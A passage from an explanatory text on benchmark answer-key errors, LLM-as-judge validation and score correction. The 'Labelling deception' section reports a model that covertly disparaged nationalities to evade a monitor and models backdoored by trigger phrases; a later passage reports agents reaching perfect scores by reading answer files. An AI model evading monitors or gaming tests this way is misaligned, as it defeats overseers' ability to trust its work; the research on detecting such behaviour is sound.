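The answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, have been disputed more publicly. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research company FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare answers in chemistry and biology with the published literature, and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. FutureHouse had an interest in the result because it builds AI agents that search scientific literature, and it noticed the errors while testing them on these questions. It also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

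Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, ran its own checks and revised its paper. According to a September 2025 update to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, these checks found an error rate of 18%. FutureHouse counted misleading answers as well as incorrect ones, which may explain part of the difference. Some of it is probably real disagreement about facts. In the post's comments, one reader states that no snakefly, a kind of insect, has ever been found in New Zealand, and another cites an encyclopedia according to which people introduced snakeflies there in the late nineteenth or early twentieth century but they did not establish themselves. Neither audit covers the exam's mathematics or humanities questions, so 29% is not an error rate for the whole exam.

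Easy questions can have wrong answer keys too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school exam, and none on an introductory college test or a doctoral one. The other reviewed questions were difficult, relied on images or referred to other questions in the exam.

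### How wrong keys distort high scores

A fixed number of wrong keys matters more as systems improve. Suppose that 5% of the keys are wrong, spread evenly over easy and hard questions, and that a system's wrong answers never match a wrong key. On 2,000 questions, a system that is truly right 60% of the time gives 1,200 right answers. The key marks 60 of these (5%) as errors, along with all 800 wrong answers. Wrong keys therefore account for 7% of the 860 marked errors.

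A system that is truly right 97% of the time gives 1,940 right answers, and the key rejects 97 of those along with the 60 wrong ones. Now the key has caused 97 of 157 marked errors, or 62%. In general, if a is the true accuracy and e is the share of wrong keys:

share of marked errors caused by the key = e × a ÷ (1 − a × (1 − e))

The numerator is the share of outputs that are correct but marked wrong because of an error in the key, and the denominator is the share of outputs marked wrong for any reason. Errors in the key account for more than half of the outputs marked wrong when true accuracy exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + e), which is about 95% here.

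| True accuracy | Reported score, 5% of keys wrong | Marked errors caused by the key | Same, 1% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.570 | 7% | 1% |
| 0.80 | 0.760 | 17% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 0.855 | 31% | 8% |
| 0.97 | 0.922 | 62% | 24% |
| 0.99 | 0.941 | 83% | 50% |

For a given share of wrong keys, the labeller is equally good in every row. With 5% wrong, its sensitivity is 0.95, its specificity is 1, and J is 0.95, so a better system still gets a better score, and differences between scores shrink by only a twentieth. But a developer who studies the stronger system's 157 marked errors to learn what it cannot do would spend most of the time on questions it answered correctly. The score also cannot exceed 95%, so progress appears to stall just below that level.

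A score above the ceiling is a warning, because a system can exceed the ceiling only by matching wrong answers in the key. It may have memorised those answers or made the same mistakes as the question writer. The calculation above assumes that no such matches occur. When they do, the key's specificity also falls below 1.

Assuming that wrong keys are spread evenly is another simplification, and the way people build hard benchmarks makes it doubtful. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) rejected questions that leading language models could answer correctly. This filter keeps hard questions, but it also keeps questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and a model gets 80% of all questions right, the filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions and none of the 50 faulty ones. The share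 of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21% (50 of 240), and expert reviewers would have to catch 40 of the 50 to bring it back to 5%. These numbers are invented, and the actual exam also went through two stages of review, but such a filter would produce a high error rate even if the question writers were careful.

The same mechanism makes failed questions a good place to look for wrong keys. *HLE-Verified* (2026), an expert revision of Humanity's Last Exam, sends a question back to its experts if several strong models all fail it, and the experts decide the answer. This uses reviewers' time efficiently, but a repair that checks only failed questions misses the wrong keys that models happened to match. The remaining errors then favour systems that make the same mistakes as the models used for screening.

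### When experts disagree

In all of these audits, an expert ultimately decides who is right, and experts are also less reliable on hard cases. The two reviews of SWE-bench Pro looked at the same 286 tasks but differed by 49. OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgements overlapped in 74% of cases for the categories of fault that the agent review had identified.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, measured how often radiologists match a reference label when the experts who set it agree and when they disagree. They used 500 chest X-rays for which five radiologists had independently recorded whether each of nine conditions was present. The majority view served as the reference label, and three other radiologists read the same images. When the first five were unanimous, the other three matched the label about 95% of the time. When the first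 five split three to two, the other three matched it about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

Their model is deliberately simple. If a share p of experts gives the majority answer on a certain kind of case, another expert with similar training will also give it with probability p, so evaluators should expect a competent person's accuracy to be no higher than p. With p at 0.9, an expert has a 99% chance of matching at least 80 labels out of 100. With p at 0.6, the chance is less than 1 in 50,000. An AI system that scores 60% on such cases might be as good as a specialist or barely better than guessing.

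Pooling clear and disputed cases can therefore hide a real difference between people and machines. When detecting medical devices such as tubes, radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98 on unanimous cases. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a reader finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.) GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 0.22 lower. On the three-to-two cases, the radiologists fell to 0.72, and the four models tested averaged 0.76. The models' performance had hardly changed, but the reference labels for these cases were too noisy to reveal the radiologists' skill. Elangovan and colleagues argue that this makes earlier claims of expert-level performance on this dataset misleading, because they rested on pooled F1 scores of 0.60 for a model and 0.62 for radiologists.

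The study treats the majority view as correct by definition. That is reasonable for questions of professional judgement, but whether a tube is in the patient's chest is a question of fact, and three radiologists out of five can be wrong about it. Adding experts would improve accuracy only slowly. If each expert is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time. If they all rely on the same misleading feature of the image, a larger panel might not help at all.

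Most answer keys do not show which questions are disputed, because they store one answer to each, often from one person. Elangovan and colleagues point out that p cannot be estimated from a single opinion, and that an adjudicator's ruling on a disagreement is just one more opinion. Dropping the disputed cases would make scores easier to interpret, but it would also remove many of the hard cases that the evaluation was supposed to cover.

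Limited time also makes human review less reliable. A reviewer with a few minutes cannot verify the answer to a question that takes a specialist hours to solve, and ends up judging whether the answer looks plausible. A wrong answer with a fluent argument is then more likely to be accepted, especially if the reviewer reads the argument before trying the problem. GPT-4 made this kind of mistake on mathematics it could do, misled by the answer it was reviewing, and people may do the same. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro formed their own view of each task from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they consulted the automated analysis. This gives some protection, but the reviewer needs enough time and expertise to form a view.

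### Labelling deception

More time and better reviewers should eventually settle the answer to a mathematics problem, but for some properties of AI systems it is unclear what evidence would settle the question. One is strategic deception, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) examine in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They define it as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes honest mistakes and other false statements made without deceptive intent.

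Several research groups are building detectors for deceptive behaviour, some of which look at a model's internal computations rather than its words. To measure a detector's sensitivity and specificity, an evaluator needs examples known to be deceptive and examples known to be honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need. Calling an example "deceptive" makes a claim about what the model believed and intended, and a transcript is not enough to establish either.

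The first obstacle is that deceptive-looking behaviour can have a simple cause. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its appearance alone, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. Of the three examples, only a poker player's bluff is strategic, because the player has a belief about what the opponent will conclude and would act differently if that belief changed.

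AI systems are hard to place on this scale. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarised loan applications, and another copy of it decided on each application from the summary alone. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor did not detect. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities without representing the monitor at all. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely in such a narrow setting, but say that confirming this would require further investigation.

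That investigation would involve changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. A dog that whines at the door to be let out to play may be deceiving its owner, or may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, the second explanation gains support. Researchers can run many such tests on a language model by editing its prompt. But the correct label for one transcript then depends on what the model would have done in other situations, so nobody can assign it from that transcript alone.

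The second obstacle is role-play. Chatbots are trained to be honest assistants and rarely deceive unprompted, so researchers often place them in a fictional scenario that encourages deception. The model may then be trying to mislead someone, or it may be playing a deceptive character because it reads the prompt as an instruction to do so. Smith and colleagues consider the correct label unclear in these cases. The third obstacle is determining what a model believes. Researchers sometimes infer that a model lied because it contradicted something it said in another context. Smith and colleagues found that a prompt can apparently change what the model believes, in which case both statements were honest.

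They consider five ways around these obstacles and expect most to run into similar problems, though they are less confident of this than of their account of the obstacles. One is to label falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes are untrue, instead of intent. Labellers would then not need to know the model's goal, but they would still need to know its beliefs, so the third obstacle remains.

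Another option is to take labels from the model's written reasoning, where a plan to deceive may appear in plain words. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models but doubt that it will be a complete solution for future ones. The doubt is serious because the detector is mainly meant to catch systems that can hide their intentions.

Researchers can also fine-tune a model to deceive, so that they know in advance when it will misbehave. Smith and colleagues call this promising, but knowing when a model will misbehave is different from knowing why. They give the example of models trained to behave badly whenever a particular phrase appears. Later work suggested that such a model may be acting on a conditioned reflex rather than deceiving strategically. Deception that occurs in ordinary use avoids the artificiality of fine-tuning and fictional prompts, but there is no record of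 what the model intended, so researchers still have to work out whether it was strategic.

The last option is to build and test detectors on simple cases and hope that they also work on complex ones. Machine learning has often succeeded this way, and Smith and colleagues do not rule it out here, but they treat it as a separate reason for optimism that does not solve the labelling problem. A reflex and a plan may have little in common inside the model, so a detector could identify every reflex and still miss plans. A calibration set made up of reflexes contains none of the complex cases that matter, and testing the detector on those cases would require examples that researchers cannot yet label with confidence.

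## Checking a labeller before relying on it

Researchers cannot yet check a deception detector properly, because they lack examples with reliable labels. Most labellers do easier tasks, such as deciding whether an answer is right, and evaluators can usually get trusted labels for a few hundred outputs. A validation study compares the labeller's verdicts with those trusted labels. The study can also mislead, and many of the problems arise before anyone computes an agreement rate.

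### Setting up a validation study

The evaluator first writes down what makes an output acceptable, what evidence counts, and how serious each kind of fault is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on automated contract and code review, describes a case where the ranking of faults mattered. One contract clause set a 36-month initial term with automatic renewal, which broke the rules for such contracts, and also contained a stray semicolon. An AI agent flagged the 36-month term, but the LLM judge marked the agent wrong for missing the semicolon. A human expert thought the judge had its priorities backwards.

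The items used to check a labeller should resemble those it will grade in use, with the same systems, topics and lengths. They should also include enough incorrect outputs to estimate specificity. If a system is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 200 outputs contains about 20 incorrect ones, and the estimate of specificity rests on those 20 alone. For a labeller with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, the 95% margin of error on the Youden index would be about 0.14 with that sample and about 0.08 with 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs. An evaluator who selects extra incorrect outputs, for example by drawing more from hard topics, needs to record how, because the sample no longer shows how common errors are.

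Experts then label the outputs without seeing the labeller's verdicts. Otherwise they may go along with a verdict, and the study would count that as agreement. Hiding the name of the system that produced each output guards against a similar bias.

Software faults can spoil good labels. In one of Wahi's pipelines, a program turned reviewers' feedback into labels by searching the metadata for a certain string. When the string was missing, the program recorded the clause as compliant, even where the reviewer's comment described a violation. In another pipeline, a faulty edit deleted the judge's grading instructions, and the judge's replies became unreadable. The program replaced each unreadable rating with a 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and an automatic check selected the broken judge as the best. Counting unreadable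 ratings separately would have exposed this fault.

### Raw agreement, kappa and the Youden index

Raw agreement, the share of items on which the verdict matches the trusted label, can be high by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, consider two raters who both give one label to 95% of items and the other label to the rest. If their choices were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

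Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if the labeller accepted the same share of outputs regardless of whether they were correct. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

The table shows these measures for the running example's labeller on unfamiliar items, where its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.50. Only the share of correct outputs changes from row to row.

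| Share of outputs that are correct | Raw agreement | Raw agreement if the labeller accepted everything | Cohen's kappa | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Raw agreement rises from 0.55 to 0.93 although the labeller has not improved. Kappa rises and then falls, because it approaches 0 when nearly all outputs are correct or nearly all incorrect. Two equally good labellers may therefore have a kappa of 0.37 on one dataset and 0.51 on another.

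Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by the Youden index or by balanced accuracy, which gives the same ranking. They argue that choosing by accuracy, precision or F1 can select judges that distort the comparison between systems. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and an evaluator has two candidate judges. One has sensitivity 0.98 and specificity 0.40, so it labels 92.2% of outputs correctly. The other has 0.90 for both and labels 90% correctly. The first judge is more accurate, but its Youden index is 0.38, against 0.80 for the second. If the system's true accuracy rose by 5 points, its score from the first judge would rise by 1.9 points and its score from the second by 4.0.

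The Youden index gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, which may not suit a judge that decides whether an answer reaches a patient. The index can also change when the error rates change, which is why the running example's pooled index fell when unfamiliar items became more common.

### Repeatability and validity

Some developers check a judge by running it twice and comparing the verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on SummaC, a benchmark in which the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article. They measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two sets of ratings. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3.

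Language models normally choose each word partly at random. Switching this off makes a judge give the same verdict every time, but the accuracy of those verdicts on the summaries still differed greatly between models. Balanced accuracy against human labels was 58.4% for Llama 3.1, 69.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 79.2% for Qwen 3 (Youden indices of 0.17, 0.39 and 0.58). Llama 3.1 did no better than with the randomness on, when a single run averaged 59.1%.

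Poor repeatability sets a minimum for a labeller's error rate, but a labeller with good repeatability can still have a high error rate. If two runs of a yes-or-no judge differ on 20% of items, one of the runs must be wrong on each of those items, so the average error rate across the two runs is at least 10%.

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) test repeatability more strictly and then treat validity as a separate question. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates students' ability from the properties of exam questions. In their model, each output has an unknown quality, and each version of the grading prompt measures it with its own precision and its own thresholds between grades. They made small changes to the prompts, adding typing errors, line breaks or synonyms, and checked whether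 the link between quality and grade stayed the same. GPT-4o met their criteria when it rated the relevance, factual consistency and fluency of news summaries. It failed on coherence because its grading varied too much between versions of the prompt.

Only judges that pass this stage are then compared with human ratings. This order makes sense because the first stage needs no human labels. But the model estimates quality from the judge's own grades, so a judge that consistently rewarded long answers could pass while measuring length instead of quality.

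### Looking for weak regions

Evaluators can find where a labeller hardly works by computing the Youden index separately by topic, difficulty, length and source model (the system that produced the output). They need a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the labeller, such as how long an expert takes to solve the question.

Validating a labeller by one attribute at a time, such as subject or source model, may not be enough. Fiedler found that Mistral Large, used as a judge, had a far lower Youden index on biology questions for Gemma 3's answers than for Qwen 2.5's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed the same pattern, with an index of 0.18 on Gemma 3's biology answers and 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's. In mathematics, its indices were 0.64 and 0.67 respectively. Validation by subject alone would have averaged the two source models, and validation by source model alone would have averaged the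 two subjects, so either would have made the judge look better on Gemma 3's biology answers than it was.

Small samples also make such comparisons hard to interpret. For Mistral Large in mathematics, the difference between the two source models had a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.02, which includes zero but also a gap almost as large as the one in biology. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for assuming equal error rates.

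The inputs that matter most may come from future models. An evaluator can simulate this by tuning the judge's prompt on outputs from some model families and validating it on a different family, or by tuning on earlier outputs and validating on later ones. A random split is a weaker test because it puts outputs from the same models, with the same habits of phrasing, on both sides. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, which is the kind of loss a random split would miss.

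An evaluator can also alter outputs in ways that should not affect their correctness, such as changing the layout or tone, and count how many verdicts change. Eiras and colleagues did this when they rewrote harmful answers as stories. The evaluator must confirm that correctness stayed the same, but can reuse the original labels for most items. A labeller can pass this test and still be wrong, for instance by accepting a false answer in every style.

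Evaluators can also plant items with known answers. They can easily create an incorrect output by changing a sign or deleting a step in a correct solution, which helps on kinds of input where the system rarely fails. Systems make subtler mistakes than these, so specificity measured on planted errors will often be too high.

Planted items can also reveal that a system has seen the answers. One of Wahi's suites of 47 contract cases accidentally included a case whose answer key required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no agent would do if it analysed the contract honestly. Some agents scored 47 out of 47 because they had found files containing the expected answers, and the same agent software scored 68.1% once Wahi removed its access to files. Passing the impossible case exposed the agents, much as solving almost impossible programming tasks exposed GPT-5.2.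 Wahi now recommends planting one such case in every suite.

### How many items a weak region requires

Suppose that a labeller is right on 90% of items in general, but on only 80% in a region that makes up 10% of the items. Its overall agreement is 89%, one point below what it would be without the weak region, so the total gives almost no warning. To notice the problem, the evaluator has to test the region by itself against the 90% standard. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall, the number of items needed in the region is about:

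((1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 86

A random sample would need about 860 items to include 86 from the region. A larger shortfall in accuracy takes fewer items to detect. If the labeller were right on only 70% of the region's items, about 24 items from the region would be enough, which would require a random sample of about 240.

These figures are for raw agreement. If the labeller's specificity falls from 90% to 80%, only incorrect outputs can reveal the drop. In a region where the system is right 80% of the time, getting 86 incorrect outputs takes 430 items. A random sample would need 4,300 items to include that many from the region, so it is far more efficient to sample the region directly.

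Searching many regions for weaknesses requires still more items in each, because some regions will look weak by chance. With ten regions, a simple adjustment divides the 5% significance level by ten, which raises the number of items needed in each region from 86 to about 139. The evaluator should also define the regions before looking at the errors, or confirm any apparent weakness on new items.

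### Checking only one kind of verdict

Expert time is expensive, so organisations often have experts check only the outputs that the labeller rejected, or many rejections and few acceptances. Calculating error rates from those labels alone causes verification bias, which also distorted the study of safety judges in which people labelled only flagged outputs.

The running example's calibration set shows the effect. The labeller accepted 761 of the 1,000 outputs and rejected 239. Suppose experts check all the rejections but only a random tenth of the acceptances.

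| | In fact correct | In fact incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, all | 722 | 39 | 761 |
| Accepted and checked | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Rejected, all checked | 38 | 201 | 239 |

The labeller's true sensitivity is 722 ÷ 760, or 0.95, and its true specificity is 201 ÷ 240, or 0.84. Among the checked outputs, sensitivity appears to be 72 ÷ 110, or 0.65, and specificity 201 ÷ 205, or 0.98. The labeller's main fault is accepting wrong answers, but the checked outputs make it look much too strict.

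In 1983, the biostatistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes published a correction for medical tests whose positive results were followed up more often than negative ones. It works here because the checked acceptances are a fair sample of all acceptances. Of the 76 checked, 72 were correct, or 94.7%. Applying that rate to all 761 acceptances gives about 721 correct outputs and 40 incorrect ones. Every rejection has a label, so the counts for rejections stay at 38 correct and 201 incorrect. The corrected sensitivity is 721 ÷ 759, or 0.95, and the corrected specificity is 201 ÷ 241, or 0.83.

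The correction is valid if the choice of outputs to check depends only on the verdict or on recorded features such as the topic. If it depends on the topic, the evaluator applies the correction within each topic and adds up the counts. The correction fails if experts pick out accepted outputs that look suspicious. It can also be noisy, because each checked acceptance stands for ten. If the experts had found two incorrect outputs among the 76, the estimated specificity would have been 0.91, and with six it would have been 0.77. If they check no acceptances, every checked output is a rejection, so sensitivity appears to be 0 and specificity 1 regardless of the labeller's accuracy, and the correction has no checked acceptances to scale up.

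### Trusted labels that come from a model

To save money, some evaluators use a language model to produce part of the trusted labels. Validation then becomes circular, because it measures how far one model agrees with another. In the running example's test set, the labeller wrongly accepts 150 of the 300 incorrect outputs on unfamiliar items. If a reference model accepted the same 150, the evaluators would count them as correct outputs that the labeller had rightly accepted. The labeller rejects all of the remaining 150 incorrect outputs, so its measured specificity would be 1 instead of 0.50.

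In a case from his own work, Wahi tested a judge of code quality on 54 software directories, with reference scores on a five-point scale. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of them. A strong model scored the other 39, after being tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. Wahi acknowledges that this used a model's scores as ground truth, which the rest of his report argues against, and explains that the alternative was having no benchmark.

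The judge's prompt reached 80% exact agreement on a tuning subset of 15 directories and 51.9% on all 54. The tuning subset was apparently the 15 directories that the engineers had scored. If so, the judge matched the engineers' scores on 12 of those 15 and the reference model's scores on 16 of the other 39. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting the prompt to the tuning cases. That is plausible, but errors by the reference model could also have lowered the agreement. Having engineers score new directories would separate the two explanations. A study that must mix human and model labels should at least report agreement separately for human-labelled items that were not used in tuning.

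### Items with several defensible ratings

Careful experts sometimes disagree because a question has more than one reasonable answer. For example, whether a comment is toxic may depend on the reader's culture. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied how such items affect the choice of LLM judge. Standard validation makes each rater pick one answer, even if they find both "yes" and "no" defensible, and treats the majority answer as the truth. Their alternative preserves this information by asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable.

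*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, using public comments that people had already rated. The ratings had been collected as forced choices, with "not toxic" and "hard to say" merged, so the researchers had to assume how many raters who chose that option would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. They then counted how often each judge made the same decision as the human raters about whether to block a comment. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first under standard validation, but under one assumption it did 34% worse than the best judge, Mistral Small. The 34% figure comes from an earlier preprint of the paper.

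| Assumed share of "not toxic or hard to say" raters who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The 34% matches the row for a share of 0.3. Standard validation selected the best judge for shares up to 0.2, so whether there is a loss, and how large it is, depends on the share, which the researchers assumed and did not measure.

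Mistral Small's figures are also suspect. A judge that flagged every comment would get the same figures if 6%, 26%, 52%, 84% and finally all of the comments counted as toxic. The table does not prove that Mistral Small behaved this way. But the measure is a form of raw agreement, which is no use for distinguishing a judge that assesses each item from one that labels them all the same when nearly every item has the same label. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the best judge can change depending on how ambiguous ratings are treated.

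The practical advice depends less on these assumptions. Adding a "maybe" option, with instructions to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, preserves information that a forced choice loses. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, judges chosen using one rating per item with this option were as good as those chosen using three ratings per item without it.

### Deciding whether the judge can replace a person

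The evaluator should decide what counts as good enough before seeing the results, and that standard depends on how the labels will be used. If accepted outputs go straight to customers, specificity may matter most. If the aim is to estimate a system's accuracy, a moderately inaccurate labeller can be acceptable, provided the evaluator measures its error rates well enough to correct for them.

Where there is no better standard than human opinion, a natural requirement is that the judge be as good as another person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a statistical test. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. The test sets aside one person and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person agrees more with the others, counting ties for both. If two people say "pass", the judge says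 "pass" and the person set aside says "fail", the judge does better on that item.

The test then compares how often the judge and the person each do at least as well as the other. Because the judge is cheaper, it gets an allowance of 10 percentage points against crowd workers, 15 against trained annotators and 20 against experts. It beats the person if its rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus the allowance. The test repeats this for every person, adjusting for multiple comparisons, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

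Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets. Within a dataset, judges that matched the majority label more often usually also compared better with individual people, but a match rate high enough to pass on one dataset could be too low on another. GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time when classifying relationships between pairs of words, but it passed because there were 16 categories and pairs of people agreed only 33% of the time. When comparing chatbot conversations, it matched the majority 68% of the time and beat none of the three experts. Such a failure means that the data did not show the judge to be good enough. It does not show that the judge is worse than a person.

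Many datasets cannot be used for this test because different people labelled different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) works on these datasets. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label and measures the agreement within each set of three. The judge passes if there is statistically significant evidence that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. Across 20 datasets, 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs passed with a standard prompt. Using each judge's best prompt raised this to 95, but trying several prompts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck.

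One dataset of small photographs had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the judges that passed were also accurate. People were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

That result may not hold when people are unreliable. If human labels are almost random, replacing one with another random label makes no difference, and in simulations a judge that guessed began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1 on a scale similar to kappa. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Even when agreement is high, both tests compare the judge with people, so a judge that shares a common human mistake is not penalised for it.

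Neither test checks for weak regions unless the evaluator splits the data. Omar and colleagues find that about 100 items are often enough to reach a verdict, but a region that makes up 10% of the items would contribute only ten, so a judge could be useless there and still pass. When Calderon and colleagues split a set of skin-lesion images by the feature being rated, all the models that could read images passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

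## Correcting a score for known labeller error

Few labellers are accurate enough to take at face value, but an evaluator who has measured a labeller's errors can correct the score for them. This is simplest when the calibration and test items come from the same distribution, for example because the evaluator picked the calibration items at random from the test items. The correction then works even if the labeller is more accurate on some items than others. In the running example, the pooled error rates from the calibration set also hold for any other large sample with nine familiar items to each unfamiliar one.

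### How far off the raw score is

The correction starts from the formula given earlier for the score that a labeller produces on average:

expected raw score = J × true accuracy + (1 − specificity)

For a labeller with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, J is 0.6. A system that is never right scores 0.30, a perfect system scores 0.90, and the raw score equals the true accuracy only when that accuracy is 0.75. Fiedler notes that the formula also applies to win rates, with "people prefer this answer" in place of "correct". Fiedler also notes that judges still make errors after developers have optimised their prompts or fine-tuned them on human labels.

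If J is negative, better systems get lower scores. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that this can happen when a model's own answers serve as the key for stronger systems. Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. System A gets those 80 right plus five others, and system B gets them right plus ten others. Whenever A or B is wrong, the model is wrong too, and with only two possible answers, they must give the same one. A therefore matches the key on 95 questions and B on 90. The effect was less extreme in a real test. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of the MMLU benchmark correctly, and using its answers as the key scrambled the order of the ten best models on a 2024 leaderboard but did not fully reverse it.

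A judge with a high agreement rate can still rank systems in the wrong order. If it agrees with the truth on 90% of outputs, it can score one system ten points too high and another ten points too low. A 90% agreement rate therefore guarantees the right order only for systems that are more than 20 points apart.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the formula above for the true accuracy:

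corrected score = (raw score + specificity − 1) ÷ J

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 test items and 200 randomly chosen calibration items, the system is right 40% of the time, and the labeller has the error rates just described. Leaving sampling noise aside, the labeller accepts 72 of the 80 correct outputs in the calibration set and rejects 84 of the 120 incorrect ones. On the test set, it accepts 540 outputs, so the raw score is 0.54, which is 14 points too high. The corrected score is (0.54 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6, or 0.40.

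In practice, all three numbers in the formula come from samples, and each adds uncertainty. If s is the raw score, a the corrected score, n the number of test items, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of correct and incorrect calibration outputs, the variance is approximately:

[s(1 − s) ÷ n + (1 − a)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ m₀ + a² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ m₁] ÷ J²

| Source of uncertainty | Contribution before dividing by J² | Share of the total |
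|---|---|---|
| Raw score, from 1,000 test items | 0.00025 | 23% |
| Specificity, from 120 incorrect outputs | 0.00063 | 60% |
| Sensitivity, from 80 correct outputs | 0.00018 | 17% |

Dividing by J² then multiplies the total by 2.8, giving a standard error of 0.054 and a 95% margin of about ±0.106. For a labeller with J = 0.2, the multiplier would be 25.

Adding test items shrinks only the first contribution. With a million items, the margin would still be ±0.093, because the extra items would not improve the evaluator's estimates of the labeller's error rates.

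Lee and colleagues build their confidence interval from this variance. They adjust for small samples by adding one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, adding about two of each to the test count, and shifting the interval's centre slightly. In the worked case, their interval runs from 0.29 to 0.51. An ordinary interval around the raw score would run from 0.51 to 0.57, which looks much more precise but misses the true value of 0.40.

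They simulated a labeller with the same error rates at 21 levels of true accuracy, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. Their 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every level. The interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few levels.

The correction can be unreliable when a labeller is close to useless, because dividing by a J near zero turns small errors into large ones. The result can fall below 0 or above 1, and Lee and colleagues then set it to the nearest limit. The corrected score also has a small bias, because the estimated error rates enter the formula as a ratio. They compare this bias with the raw score's for a labeller with equal sensitivity and specificity and a calibration set split evenly between correct and incorrect outputs. They calculate that the corrected score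 is less biased once the calibration set exceeds about 3 items if sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, and about 30 if both are 0.6. These thresholds concern only average error, and a corrected score based on 30 items would be far too noisy to use.

### Tests on human votes

Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. For each of six models, they estimated how often people preferred its answer to a randomly chosen opponent's. GPT-4.1-mini acted as the judge. They treated the human votes as the truth, used a random 10% of the comparisons for calibration and the rest for testing, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

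The correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits. But the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, too wide to reliably separate GPT-4, whose true win rate was 0.850, from Claude-v1, whose true win rate was 0.786.

Results for the ranking of the six models were mixed. The table shows how often the estimated ranking was exactly right.

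| Judge | Share of comparisons used for calibration | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
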